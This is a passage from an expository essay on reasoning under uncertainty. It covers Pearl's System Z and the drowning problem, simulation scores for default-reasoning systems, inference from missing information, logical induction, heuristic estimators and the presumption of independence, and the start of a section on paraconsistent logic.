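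That is why "male birds fly" does not follow in P. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 birds fly and that the 50 that can't are the only males. "Birds fly" then has a probability of 0.95 and "male birds fly" has a probability of 0. Thorn, Eichhorn and colleagues, in *Qualitative Probabilistic Inference with Default Inheritance*, note that a distribution like this exists whenever the premise's probability is below 1. So no inference from a class to a subclass can be guaranteed in general.

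However, inheritance can go badly wrong only for small subclasses, such as penguins. If half the birds were male, the 50 flightless birds could make up at most 10% of the males, so at least 90% of males would fly. In general, the share of a subclass that breaks a rule is at most the rule's error rate divided by the subclass's share of the whole class.

### How Z blocks known exceptions

System Z, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed in 1990, lets a subclass inherit a property unless the knowledge base contains information against it. It works in three steps:

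1. Put a rule in level 0 if there is a possible situation in which its condition and conclusion are both true and no rule is broken.
2. Set those rules aside and repeat the test on the remaining rules to get level 1, and so on.
3. To answer a question about some class, drop the lowest levels until the remaining rules are consistent with the existence of a member of that class. Then treat those rules as having no exceptions and reason classically.

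Thorn and colleagues apply this to four rules: birds fly, birds have wings, penguins are birds, and penguins don't fly. The first two rules belong to level 0 because a winged, flying bird that is not a penguin satisfies both and breaks none of the four. The two rules about penguins belong to level 1 because no penguin can satisfy all four.

A male bird can satisfy all four rules, so the reasoner keeps them all and concludes that male birds fly. For penguins it has to drop level 0, and the remaining rules imply that penguins don't fly. But level 0 also contains the rule about wings, so the reasoner can no longer conclude that penguins have wings. This is the drowning problem, where a subclass that is an exception in one property also loses all the others it would have inherited.

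Schurz and Thorn (2012), in *Reward versus risk in uncertain inference*, gave a condition under which Z keeps the sum bound. Suppose the conclusion is "C normally implies D". The bound holds if every premise "Aᵢ normally implies Bᵢ" satisfies

P(not Aᵢ or Bᵢ | C) ≥ P(Bᵢ | Aᵢ).

In the example, C is "male bird", and the condition is that male birds fly at least as often as birds in general. This is true if a bird's sex makes no difference to whether it flies, so the condition resembles an assumption of independence. But in this simple case it is also what the reasoner wanted to infer. The theorem makes the assumption explicit, and the reasoner still needs a reason to believe it.

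Quasi-classical reasoning (QC) treats "birds fly" as "not a bird, or flies". Suppose 100 of 1,000 animals are birds, and all the birds fly except five penguins. The statement is then true of 995 animals but false of every penguin. QC can rely on such a statement only if its error rate is far smaller than the share of cases the conclusion is about.

### Tests in simulated worlds

The theorems show that Z's bounds can fail, but not how often. Thorn and Schurz measured this in simulated worlds with four yes-or-no variables, which give sixteen possible situations. They considered 464 conditionals, in which each variable appears at most once, possibly negated, and the only connective is "and".

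In each run, a program assigned random probabilities to the situations. It then picked three premises at random from the conditionals with a probability of at least 0.9. Each system received these premises with their exact probabilities, derived every conditional it could, and gave each one a lower bound on its probability. The program compared these bounds with the true probabilities.

The researchers also controlled how orderly the worlds were, as measured by entropy. With sixteen situations, entropy is 4 when all are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. A law such as "a always implies b" lowers entropy by excluding some situations. If the remaining situations are equally likely, one such law gives an entropy of about 3.6, and two separate laws give about 3.2. Thorn and Schurz consider worlds with entropy below 2 unrealistically orderly. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs at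 each entropy level.

| Entropy | Conclusions from O | Added by P | Added by Z | Of these, too high | Added by QC | Of these, too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.07 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 23.2 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 20.2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 35.2 | 24.8 | 43 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 40.2 | 29.8 | 53 | 50.8 |

O and P never overstate a probability, but they yield very few conclusions. At entropy 3, O's three conclusions were hardly more than the three premises, since every premise follows from itself. Z added about 23 conclusions, of which 16 overstated the probability. QC added about 21 more, and nearly all of those overstated it too.

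An error rate of about 70% seems to rule Z out. But it counts every bound above the true probability as an error, even one that is too high by 0.0001. Thorn and Schurz therefore used three scores that also take the size of an error into account:

- The distance score is one third minus the gap between the bound and the true probability. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by one third on average, so a positive score is better than guessing.
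- The price score, which they named after the game show *The Price Is Right*, gives a correct bound its own value and subtracts the excess when a bound is too high.
- The utility score is the expected gain of someone who uses the bound to decide which bets to accept at random prices.

| Entropy | Z's additions: distance | Z's additions: price | Z's additions: utility | QC's additions: distance | QC's additions: price | QC's additions: utility |
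|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.37 | 0.84 | 0.38 | −0.43 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 4.44 | 3.7 | 1.29 | −3.62 | −9.9 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.40 | −8.6 | −21.3 | −0.06 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −1.6 | 2.87 | −10.2 | −24.5 | −0.07 |
| 1 | −0.7 | −4.0 | 3.22 | −11.1 | −26.5 | −0.08 |

At entropy 3, Z's additional bounds differed from the true probabilities by only about 0.14 on average. These small errors also explain the positive price score. A correct bound of 0.9 scores 0.9, while the same bound scores −0.15 if the true probability is 0.75. Six such errors cancel one correct bound, so seven correct bounds can outweigh sixteen that are too high.

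As worlds become more orderly, Z's price score turns negative between entropy 2 and 1.5, and its distance score between 1.5 and 1. When a reasoner infers that male birds fly, it assumes that flying males are not much rarer than other flying birds. In a very orderly world, a few situations have nearly all the probability, so one group is always far rarer than the other and about half of these inferences go wrong. Order also helps Z by making the premises more reliable. Both scores were highest at entropy 3, where neither effect was extreme.

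The utility score kept rising because it gives little weight to conditions that are rarely true. As the arithmetic about male birds showed, inheritance fails badly only for small subclasses, and bets about them seldom apply. This is reassuring for someone who makes many small bets, but not for a doctor who gives a normally safe drug to one of the few patients with a dangerous allergy to it, since a rare error can be very harmful.

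QC's additions never had a positive average score in this test, although their utility at entropy 3.5 was indistinguishable from zero. Most of them are inferences that Z blocks because of a known exception. For example, the reasoner gives a high probability to a penguin flying even though it has a premise that penguins don't fly.

QC did slightly better with less reliable premises. In *A Utility Based Evaluation of Logico-Probabilistic Systems*, Thorn and Schurz (2013) varied the premises' minimum probability from 0.5 to 0.9999 and found that QC's additions often had a small positive utility. But they scored worse than assigning every conditional a lower bound of one half regardless of the premises. The positive scores therefore came from a measure that rewards almost any definite estimate, and don't show that QC used its premises well. Z's additions scored higher than all the methods that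 ignored the premises.

Thorn and colleagues also tested MinC, a system that avoids the drowning problem and so can infer that penguins have wings. In 5,000 runs with four premises of at least 0.9, it drew about 5,600 more conclusions than Z but made about 5,400 more overestimates. The conclusions that only MinC drew scored hardly better than guesses on the distance score, though they did better with premises of at least 0.99. The researchers consider MinC promising, but these figures give little reason to prefer it to Z when premises are only moderately reliable.

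### What the simulations can support

Schurz and Thorn concluded that Z offers the best balance between reward and risk. That seems right for someone who needs an estimate and has nothing better, but not for someone who needs a guarantee, because most of Z's additional lower bounds were too high. Thorn and Schurz suggest reducing the bounds, by an amount that depends on the entropy of the environment when that entropy is known, but leave the size of the correction to later work.

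Thorn and Schurz's test was also very small, with four variables and three premises, so it provides little evidence about knowledge bases with thousands of rules. It left out conditionals that contain "or". They expect the ranking of the systems to stay the same for inferences from more or fewer premises, but they had not checked this separately.

The simulated worlds also differed from real knowledge because the program drew their probabilities independently, so nothing in particular made a subclass resemble the rest of its class. Real male birds resemble other birds because they share most of their anatomy. People also choose which rules to write down, and someone who records that birds fly will probably mention penguins. Both differences suggest that Z would do better on everyday knowledge than in the simulations, but only a test on real rules could confirm this.

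### When missing information is evidence

Under the closed-world assumption, a system treats any statement it has no record of as false. People do this too, though more selectively. In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975) studied the strategies people use to answer geography questions when they lack the facts, and built some of these strategies into SCHOLAR, a program that taught students through dialogue.

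Collins and colleagues distinguished closed worlds, where the reasoner knows every object and relation, from open ones. A reasoner with a complete catalogue of moon rocks that lists no basalt can sensibly answer "no" when asked whether the astronauts brought any back. If it has only a small geography database that lists no volcanoes in the United States, it should answer "I don't know" when asked whether there are any. Closed sets can exist within an open world. Most American adults know the states well enough to be sure that Moldavia isn't one of them, even if they can't list all fifty, but they may not know whether it is a country. Since most sets are open, Collins and colleagues proposed marking the closed ones in memory and applying closed-world reasoning only to those.

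People often treat a set as closed without good reason, assuming that if they can recall only one value, there is only one. One person, asked whether Philadelphia is in New Jersey, answered that it is in Pennsylvania. That answer rules out New Jersey only if there is just one Philadelphia, but there is another in Mississippi, and there could have been one in New Jersey.

People also reason as in Moore's example, where someone concludes that he has no older brother because he would know about one. One person, asked whether any South American country besides Venezuela produced oil, replied "Not particularly" and added that only Venezuela was making money from it. The speaker knew of no other important producer and took this as evidence that there was none. In fact, other countries in the region were making money from oil, though less than Venezuela. SCHOLAR used a similar test. To decide whether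 Guyana produces rubber, it checked how much information it had stored about Guyana's farm products and how important rubber was in the countries it had recorded as producers.

People also estimate unknown quantities from related ones. One person, asked how many piano tuners there are in New York, recalled three or four in New Haven, which has about 300,000 people. That is roughly one for every 100,000, which gives 70 for New York's 7 million. The person then lowered the answer to "50 or 60". Such an estimate assumes that the number of piano tuners is roughly proportional to the population.

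Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, tested when people treat a gap in someone's knowledge as evidence. Fourteen students rated how likely various events were, from −5 for certainly false to +5 for certainly true. In one scenario, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but not a robin, and the students judged whether she had ever seen a robin. Across the scenarios, the average rating was 1.26 when the students knew nothing about the person's memory, and −0.78 when they knew the person did not remember the event. The average fell to −1.46 if the person was an expert on the subject, but was −0.10 for a novice. The drop was also much larger for memorable events than for forgettable ones.

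This pattern is sensible because a missing record is stronger evidence against an event the more likely the event was to be recorded if it happened. The table shows how likely an event still is after a search finds no record of it, assuming it had a 50% chance beforehand and the records contain no false entries.

| Chance that the records would show the event if it had happened | Probability of the event after finding no record |
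|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

Someone who can't remember shaking hands with a president can be fairly sure it never happened, because few people would forget it, but failing to remember a handshake with a junior diplomat is much weaker evidence. The experiment measured what people count as evidence, not how often they are right. Gentner and Collins also cite research showing that people are systematically overconfident about their general knowledge. Such people would expect to remember more than they do, so they would be too ready to conclude that something they don't remember is false.

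The table starts from even odds, but the closed-world assumption usually concerns things that are unlikely to begin with. It can therefore have a high overall success rate and still often be wrong on the questions people ask. If an airline connects only 1% of all pairs of cities and its database lists only half of those routes, the assumption is right about more than 99% of the pairs with no entry. But it is wrong about half of the airline's actual routes, which are the pairs travellers are most likely to ask about.

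To draw a conclusion from a missing entry, a reasoner needs separate evidence that the records cover the matter. An airline that builds its schedule from its own list of flights has such evidence. The chess player who had never heard of castling had learned only some of the rules, and so lacked it. A player who has read the complete laws can safely conclude that any move the laws do not allow is illegal.

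## Estimating statements that have not been proved

A reasoner may have all the premises it needs but not enough time to work out what follows. Schwering's program LIMBO can stop without settling a question. This is sound, but someone who has to act before the search ends may want to know which answer is more likely. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, raises the problem for programs that cooperate with another program only if they can prove, within a fixed budget, that it will cooperate too. If such a program doesn't find a proof in time, a well-supported conjecture that the other will cooperate has no more effect on its decision than a wild guess.

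### Why ordinary probability theory gives no help

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons you might be unsure what a computer will print. You may not know its input, such as the result of a coin toss, which you could learn by looking at the coin. Or you may know the program and the input exactly but not have had time to work out the output, such as the 87,653rd decimal digit of π, which you can learn only by calculating it.

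The laws of probability forbid giving each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%, as someone who hasn't done the calculation naturally would. If A entails B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is 7, the axioms of arithmetic entail that it is 7, so this statement must be at least as probable as the axioms, which have probability 1. If the digit is not 7, the axioms entail that as well, so the probability that it is 7 must be 0. Coherent probabilities, meaning those that obey the laws, therefore require logical omniscience. Bayes' theorem describes how to revise probabilities after an observation, but it can't change probabilities that are already 0 or 1.

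The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the law should apply only to entailments the reasoner has already recognised. That restriction permits the 10% but also 90%, so it doesn't tell the reasoner what to believe before finding the proof.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proved that coherent probabilities for arithmetic are also impossible to compute. If a program could compute them, it could go through all arithmetical statements in order and add each statement or its negation to a collection, choosing one that keeps the probability of the whole collection positive. At least one of them always does, because the probabilities of the two possible enlarged collections add up to that of the collection so far. The program would then list a consistent set of statements that includes the axioms and settles every arithmetical question, which Gödel's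 first incompleteness theorem rules out.

The best a program can do is produce a series of guesses that approaches a coherent probability in the limit. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless in itself, because one never knows how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Logical induction also approaches coherence only in the limit, but its guesses must meet a further condition along the way.

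### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each statement as a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The probability of a statement on day n is the price of its share that day. Three things determine whether the prices are reasonable:

- A slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
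- Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the day's prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to choose its strategy for day n grows at most polynomially with n.
- A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a bounded loss.

A possible world labels every statement true or false, consistently with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and with the theorems published so far. Each possible world gives a trader's holdings a value, even before all the theorems are known. The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and the worlds still possible on each day, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices, computed by an algorithm, that no efficient trader can exploit.

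Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents even after the deductive process publishes this theorem on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day never risks more than $5. From day 10 every share is certainly worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, which means prices like these fail the test.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the process publishes "A or B", but neither A nor B is provable. A trader who has bought ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has spent $5. At least one of A and B is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10. This is reasoning by cases, as in the puzzle of the three blocks.

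The test is a weaker form of an older argument for the laws of probability, which is that a person whose probabilities break the laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who knows just one logical fact that the person doesn't can arrange such bets, so only a logically omniscient person is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require protection only against traders with limited computing time.

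### How the algorithm finds the prices

The algorithm simulates the traders and chooses prices that leave them nothing to gain. It works in four steps:

1. **List the traders.** A program can generate a list of strategies that includes every efficient trader. The algorithm can't simulate infinitely many at once, so it lets the kth trader start on day k.
2. **Cap their budgets.** For each trader, it makes copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each copy trades like the original until it risks losing more than its budget in some possible world, and then trades less or stops.
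3. **Combine them.** It merges the copies into one large trader, the trading firm. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. Adding b/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ over all k and b gives 2, so the firm can never lose more than $2.
4. **Set the prices.** It looks for prices at which the firm's trades on day n gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. Over all days, the firm then gains at most $1.

Such prices exist because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. From any trial prices, we can raise the price of each share the firm wants to buy and lower the price of each share it wants to sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. The theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys a share only if it costs $1 and sells one only if it costs nothing, and neither trade can make a profit. The algorithm needs only an approximation to these prices, so the firm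 may still gain a tiny amount.

Suppose some efficient trader could exploit the market. Its possible loss is bounded, so a copy with a large enough budget would make the same trades and also gain without limit. That copy has a fixed share of the firm, and the other copies together lose at most $2. The firm would therefore gain without limit, but step 4 caps its gain at $1. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

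Brouwer's theorem applies only if trades change gradually as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could profit at every price from the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" by buying it below 50 cents and selling it at 50 cents or more. If the trader must move gradually from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive all their main theorems from the criterion, usually by describing a trader who would get rich if the theorem were false. For example, they prove that the price of every statement converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time.

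The limiting prices are also coherent. The price of a theorem tends to $1 and the price of a refutable statement tends to $0. If two statements exclude each other, the price of "one or the other" tends to the sum of their prices. But these properties are easy to achieve, for example by pricing everything at $0 and raising each theorem to $1 once someone has proved it. The more useful results concern the prices of statements before they are proved.

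Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run as its input n grows, and no general proof covers all inputs. One can still prove the statement for each input by running the program. Writing down "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" takes little time even when checking it would take centuries. Logical inductors satisfy the following theorem for any such sequence φ₁, φ₂, … of theorems that an efficient program can write down, where Pₙ(φₙ) is the price of the nth theorem on day n:

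Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

The prices rise before the deductive process reaches the proofs, and this lead can grow without limit. If they did not rise early, a trader would profit repeatedly by buying underpriced theorems in the sequence and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who had reason to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new formulas after checking enough of his earlier unproved ones.

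Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient program can find. An example is the digits of π at positions that grow too fast for the digits to be computed in time, assuming that no efficient method predicts them. If the nth statement is priced on day n, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents, an estimate that coherent probabilities could not give. Each statement's price later goes to $0 or $1, when the calculation of its digit is complete.

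The prices are also calibrated in a limited sense. If the share of true statements among those priced near 80 cents converges, it converges to about 80%, but it may never converge. For example, statements could come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with a different unpredictable digit of π deciding the truth of each whole group. A price of 50 cents is right for each statement, but after a billion in a row turn out true, the share of true statements will be far above 50%.

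A logical inductor can also put prices on statements about its own prices. On a statement such as "the price of this statement on day n is below 80 cents", the price settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. More usefully, today's price tends to equal the expected value of any later price. A reasoner using these prices won't say that a statement is unlikely today but that tomorrow it will rightly seem probable. In rough form, the self-trust theorem is

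P(φ, given that the later price of φ exceeds p) ≥ p, approximately.

For instance, on the assumption that further thought will raise a conjecture's probability above 95%, a reasoner already gives it a probability of about 95% or more. The reasoner thus trusts its later estimates, but this trust does not prove that its reasoning is sound. Such a proof faces a separate obstacle.

### Guarantees without a date

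For any margin of error, these theorems guarantee a day after which the prices stay within it, but they set no limit on how late that day may be. A logical inductor also still meets the criterion if its prices on finitely many days are replaced. An algorithm could therefore output arbitrary prices for the first million days and still meet the criterion, so someone who needs an answer on day 1,000 has no guarantee about the price that day.

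At any finite time the prices can also contradict each other. Mercier and colleagues showed that no computable prices for all arithmetical statements are coherent. Since an algorithm computes the prices, each day's prices for these statements must break the laws of probability somewhere. The criterion only prevents efficient traders from making unlimited money from these violations.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a general claim, its price converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1, even if every instance of the claim is provable. No computable method that is coherent in the limit can make the price of every general claim approach $1 as more of its instances are proved.

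The most obvious practical obstacle is running time. The algorithm finds its prices by exhaustive search, and just 100 statements priced to the nearest cent have about 10²⁰⁰ possible combinations of prices. It also spreads its effort over all statements instead of concentrating on the one that matters to a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues fairly call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", but they showed that good reasoning about unproved statements can be defined precisely and that some algorithm meets the definition.

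### Presuming independence

Mathematicians who estimate an unproved quantity don't usually wait for a record of similar cases. They use an argument that falls short of proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out to describe such arguments precisely. The central step is one that the mathematician Terence Tao had described in 2012. If you have estimates for two quantities X and Y, and no information about how they are related, estimate their product as

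E(XY) = E(X) × E(Y).

You keep this estimate until someone points out a connection between X and Y. The presumption of independence is a default, like the rule that birds fly, but it concerns a mathematical fact and gives a number.

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². Adding this up for all n below one million gives an estimate of about 6,250 twin prime pairs.

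But the two events are related. If n is a prime above 2, it is odd, so n + 2 is also odd and twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Exactly one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is divisible by 3, so the chance that 3 divides neither n nor n + 2 is 1/3. Independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the estimate must be multiplied by 3/4. The table continues the calculation, with estimates rounded to the nearest 50.

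| Prime considered | Chance it divides neither n nor n + 2, if independent | Actual chance | Correction | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | – | – | 6,250 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | × 2 | 12,500 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | × 3/4 | 9,350 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | × 15/16 | 8,800 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | × 35/36 | 8,550 |
| all primes | – | – | × 1.32 in total | 8,250 |

The true number is 8,169. The first estimate is nearly a quarter too low, and the fully corrected estimate is only 1% too high. The first correction was valid, but it made the estimate much worse because it doubled a number that needed to rise by less than a third.

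Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons why such an estimate can be wrong. The first is chance. The simple argument gives an estimate of about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or three would not be surprising. The second is that someone may notice a new connection. For example, if we presume independence, we expect infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 accounted only for chance, not for the possibility that the argument had missed something.

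The method also works outside number theory. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can try all 2²⁵⁶ inputs of 256 bits to see whether one gives all zeros. But if the output bits behave like independent coin tosses, each input has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of giving all zeros, and the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal standard, they relied on their own sense of what is convincing.

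### What a heuristic estimator should do

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof and accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules. Christiano and colleagues looked for a similar program, a heuristic estimator, for arguments that fall short of proof. It takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. It has to accept several arguments because one argument can overturn another's conclusion. The estimator doesn't generate arguments, so its estimates are only as good as the arguments it receives.

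They proposed six conditions:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Given a proof that X is at least 0, the estimate of X is never negative, whatever other arguments come with it.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

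The fourth and sixth requirements are still informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or gives a reason to think two quantities are related. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six.

Simple methods fail even on small examples. One method is to take the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove more about them. The midpoint rule gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of one half. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination is true.

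A better candidate works on circuits, which compute an output from random bits through a series of steps such as "and" and "or". Starting from the inputs, it estimates the probability that each step gives a 1, always treating the two values that enter a step as independent. In one small circuit with three input bits, the output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. Each intermediate value has a probability of 3/8, so the estimate for the output is

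3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%.

The true probability is 2/8, or 25%. The two intermediate values share an input, so they agree more often than independent values would. A more elaborate version lets the user specify which correlations to track. This can improve the estimates, but the version that Christiano and colleagues tried often returned "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. The main unsolved difficulty is combining partial information about correlations without producing such impossible values.

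The estimate is deliberately not required to improve with every new argument. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and nothing more is known, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. This sometimes happens by chance, and a person who selects which true arguments to present can usually make it happen on purpose. The proved statements remain true however selectively someone presents the proofs.

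### Errors that the estimator could have predicted

The six conditions allow some poor estimators, so researchers looked for additional conditions. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it predicted that its estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised the estimate.

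Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Before any digits are computed, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, which is exact. Before each proof, there was no reason to expect the estimate to rise rather than fall.

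Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y from the set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The first formal version of the principle is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The estimator's current estimate of a quantity should equal its estimate of the value it would output after being given more arguments. A second version of this condition also forbids errors that can be predicted from the estimates of other quantities. For example, if Y tends to be higher than estimated when the estimate of X is high, adding a suitable multiple of the estimate of X could improve the estimate of Y.

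An estimator could satisfy the first equation merely by recognising questions about its own output and copying the required answer. The 2024 paper therefore also considers a test that compares estimates with the true values. The errors must average zero over a known distribution of problems, even when weighted by chosen predictors. For one task, estimating the expected product of related normally distributed variables, the paper proves that computing such an estimate by a linear formula is #P-hard. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting every solution to a puzzle like the three-colouring one, and computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm exists for them. A fast program may therefore only be able to make its errors approximately unpredictable.

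### Competing with random sampling

Neither set of conditions limits how far an estimate may be from the truth. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation where several of these authors worked, turned to a goal that does limit this error. The center's *Competing with sampling* calls it the matching sampling principle. One way to estimate a program's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results. With 1/ε² inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the outputs. The principle is that for every kind of program, some estimator can be at least as accurate in about the same time by reasoning from the program's structure, given a short explanation of that structure.

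The motive for this work is that sampling is impractical for very rare events. Suppose an event needs three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take around 10¹⁸ samples to see it once. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately from about a million samples and multiply the results. The organisation wants to use such estimates to find how often an AI model would do something catastrophic, without waiting for it to happen.

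Unlike sampling, the estimator may not assume that unseen cases resemble the ones it has checked. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers have an even number of prime factors, their scores sum to 40. Sampling then gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. Presuming instead that the unchecked numbers are evenly split and unrelated gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The second estimate is far better if that presumption is right, since an excess of 40 in 1,000 could easily arise by chance.

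If the presumption is wrong, the answer can be absurd. Suppose an argument that uses little information about a program's structure predicts an average output of 0, and the program then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. The structural estimate would stay close to 0 because nothing in the argument links the tested inputs to the rest, and it would change substantially only given an explanation of why the program outputs 1.

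The case for relying on such estimates therefore depends on whether explanations always exist. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's account of why mathematicians believe, without proof, that every digit appears equally often in π. He proposed that a departure from this pattern for no reason would be an outrageous coincidence. The paper conjectures that every circuit with a certain property, which would be astonishing in a random circuit, has an explanation that a fast program can check. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. This result makes the weak form more valuable to prove but no more likely to be true.

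There has been more progress on the estimators. By the end of 2025, the Alignment Research Center had an estimator that competes with sampling at estimating the share of space enclosed by randomly chosen flat boundaries, and had extended it to random logical formulas. It later found an estimator for neural networks with random weights. Averaged over the weights, this reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling. The center has also opened a public contest to improve these methods. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that someone has to find and describe, and the center reports that its researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

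### What a reasoner with a deadline gets

The table compares these methods with the limited reasoners that split on a fixed number of unknowns.

| Method | Answer at the deadline | Guarantee at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Limited reasoning at a fixed level | a conclusion, or none | any conclusion follows from the premises |
| Logical inductor | a price for any statement | none, only that prices become good eventually |
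| General heuristic estimator, if someone finds one | an estimate from the arguments so far | estimates fit together and respect the proofs supplied |
| Estimator that matches sampling | an estimate within a set running time | average squared error no worse than sampling's, for the problems solved so far |

Suppose someone must estimate by tomorrow how many twin primes lie below some enormous number. A limited reasoner will probably find no proof and give no answer. Logical induction would eventually assign a good probability to any claim about the count, but perhaps not by tomorrow. Showing it the argument from independence wouldn't help immediately, because, as Christiano, Neyman and Xu point out, it would rely on such arguments only after they had predicted well. The argument takes a few minutes and gives a definite number, but its error has no limit if it leaves out a connection.

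For a single urgent question, the heuristic argument seems the better choice, provided the user treats its result as an estimate and looks for connections the argument may have missed. The count below one million is some evidence that this argument has missed nothing large. There is no similar evidence for an estimate about a new circuit whose structure nobody has examined, even if the calculation is just as careful.

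## Contradictory and separately stored beliefs

An estimate without proof can be wrong, but at least it is one definite answer. A reasoner whose premises contradict each other can use classical logic to prove any answer. Suppose one message places Ann at the museum and another denies it. Three lines then put her on the moon:

1. Ann is at the museum, so she is at the museum or on the moon.
2. Ann is not at the museum.
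3. So she is on the moon.

Line 1 adds an alternative to a given statement, and line 3 keeps the alternative that line 2 does not rule out. Both steps are valid in classical logic, and any other statement could replace the one about the moon. Logicians call this result explosion, and they call a logic that blocks it paraconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces the argument to William of Soissons in the twelfth century.

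A large knowledge base probably contains a contradiction, because its sources disagree and people make mistakes entering data. Suppose two hospital departments record the same 10,000 facts, and each independently gets one entry in a thousand wrong. They will disagree on about 20 facts, and the chance that they agree on all 10,000 is about one in 500 million. A program can find these conflicts by comparing the two records, but others appear only after a long deduction. No algorithm can decide in general whether a set of first-order statements is consistent, so cleaning up the data can't guarantee consistency.

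Contradictory information can still be useful. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, electrons orbit the nucleus without radiating energy. Maxwell's equations, which were also part of the theory, require an orbiting electron to radiate. Physicists used the theory without inferring every possible statement about electrons from this contradiction, so they must have restricted their inferences somehow.

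### Reasoning within fragments

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), described a contradiction among his own former beliefs:

- Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
- The nearby railway runs roughly north–south.
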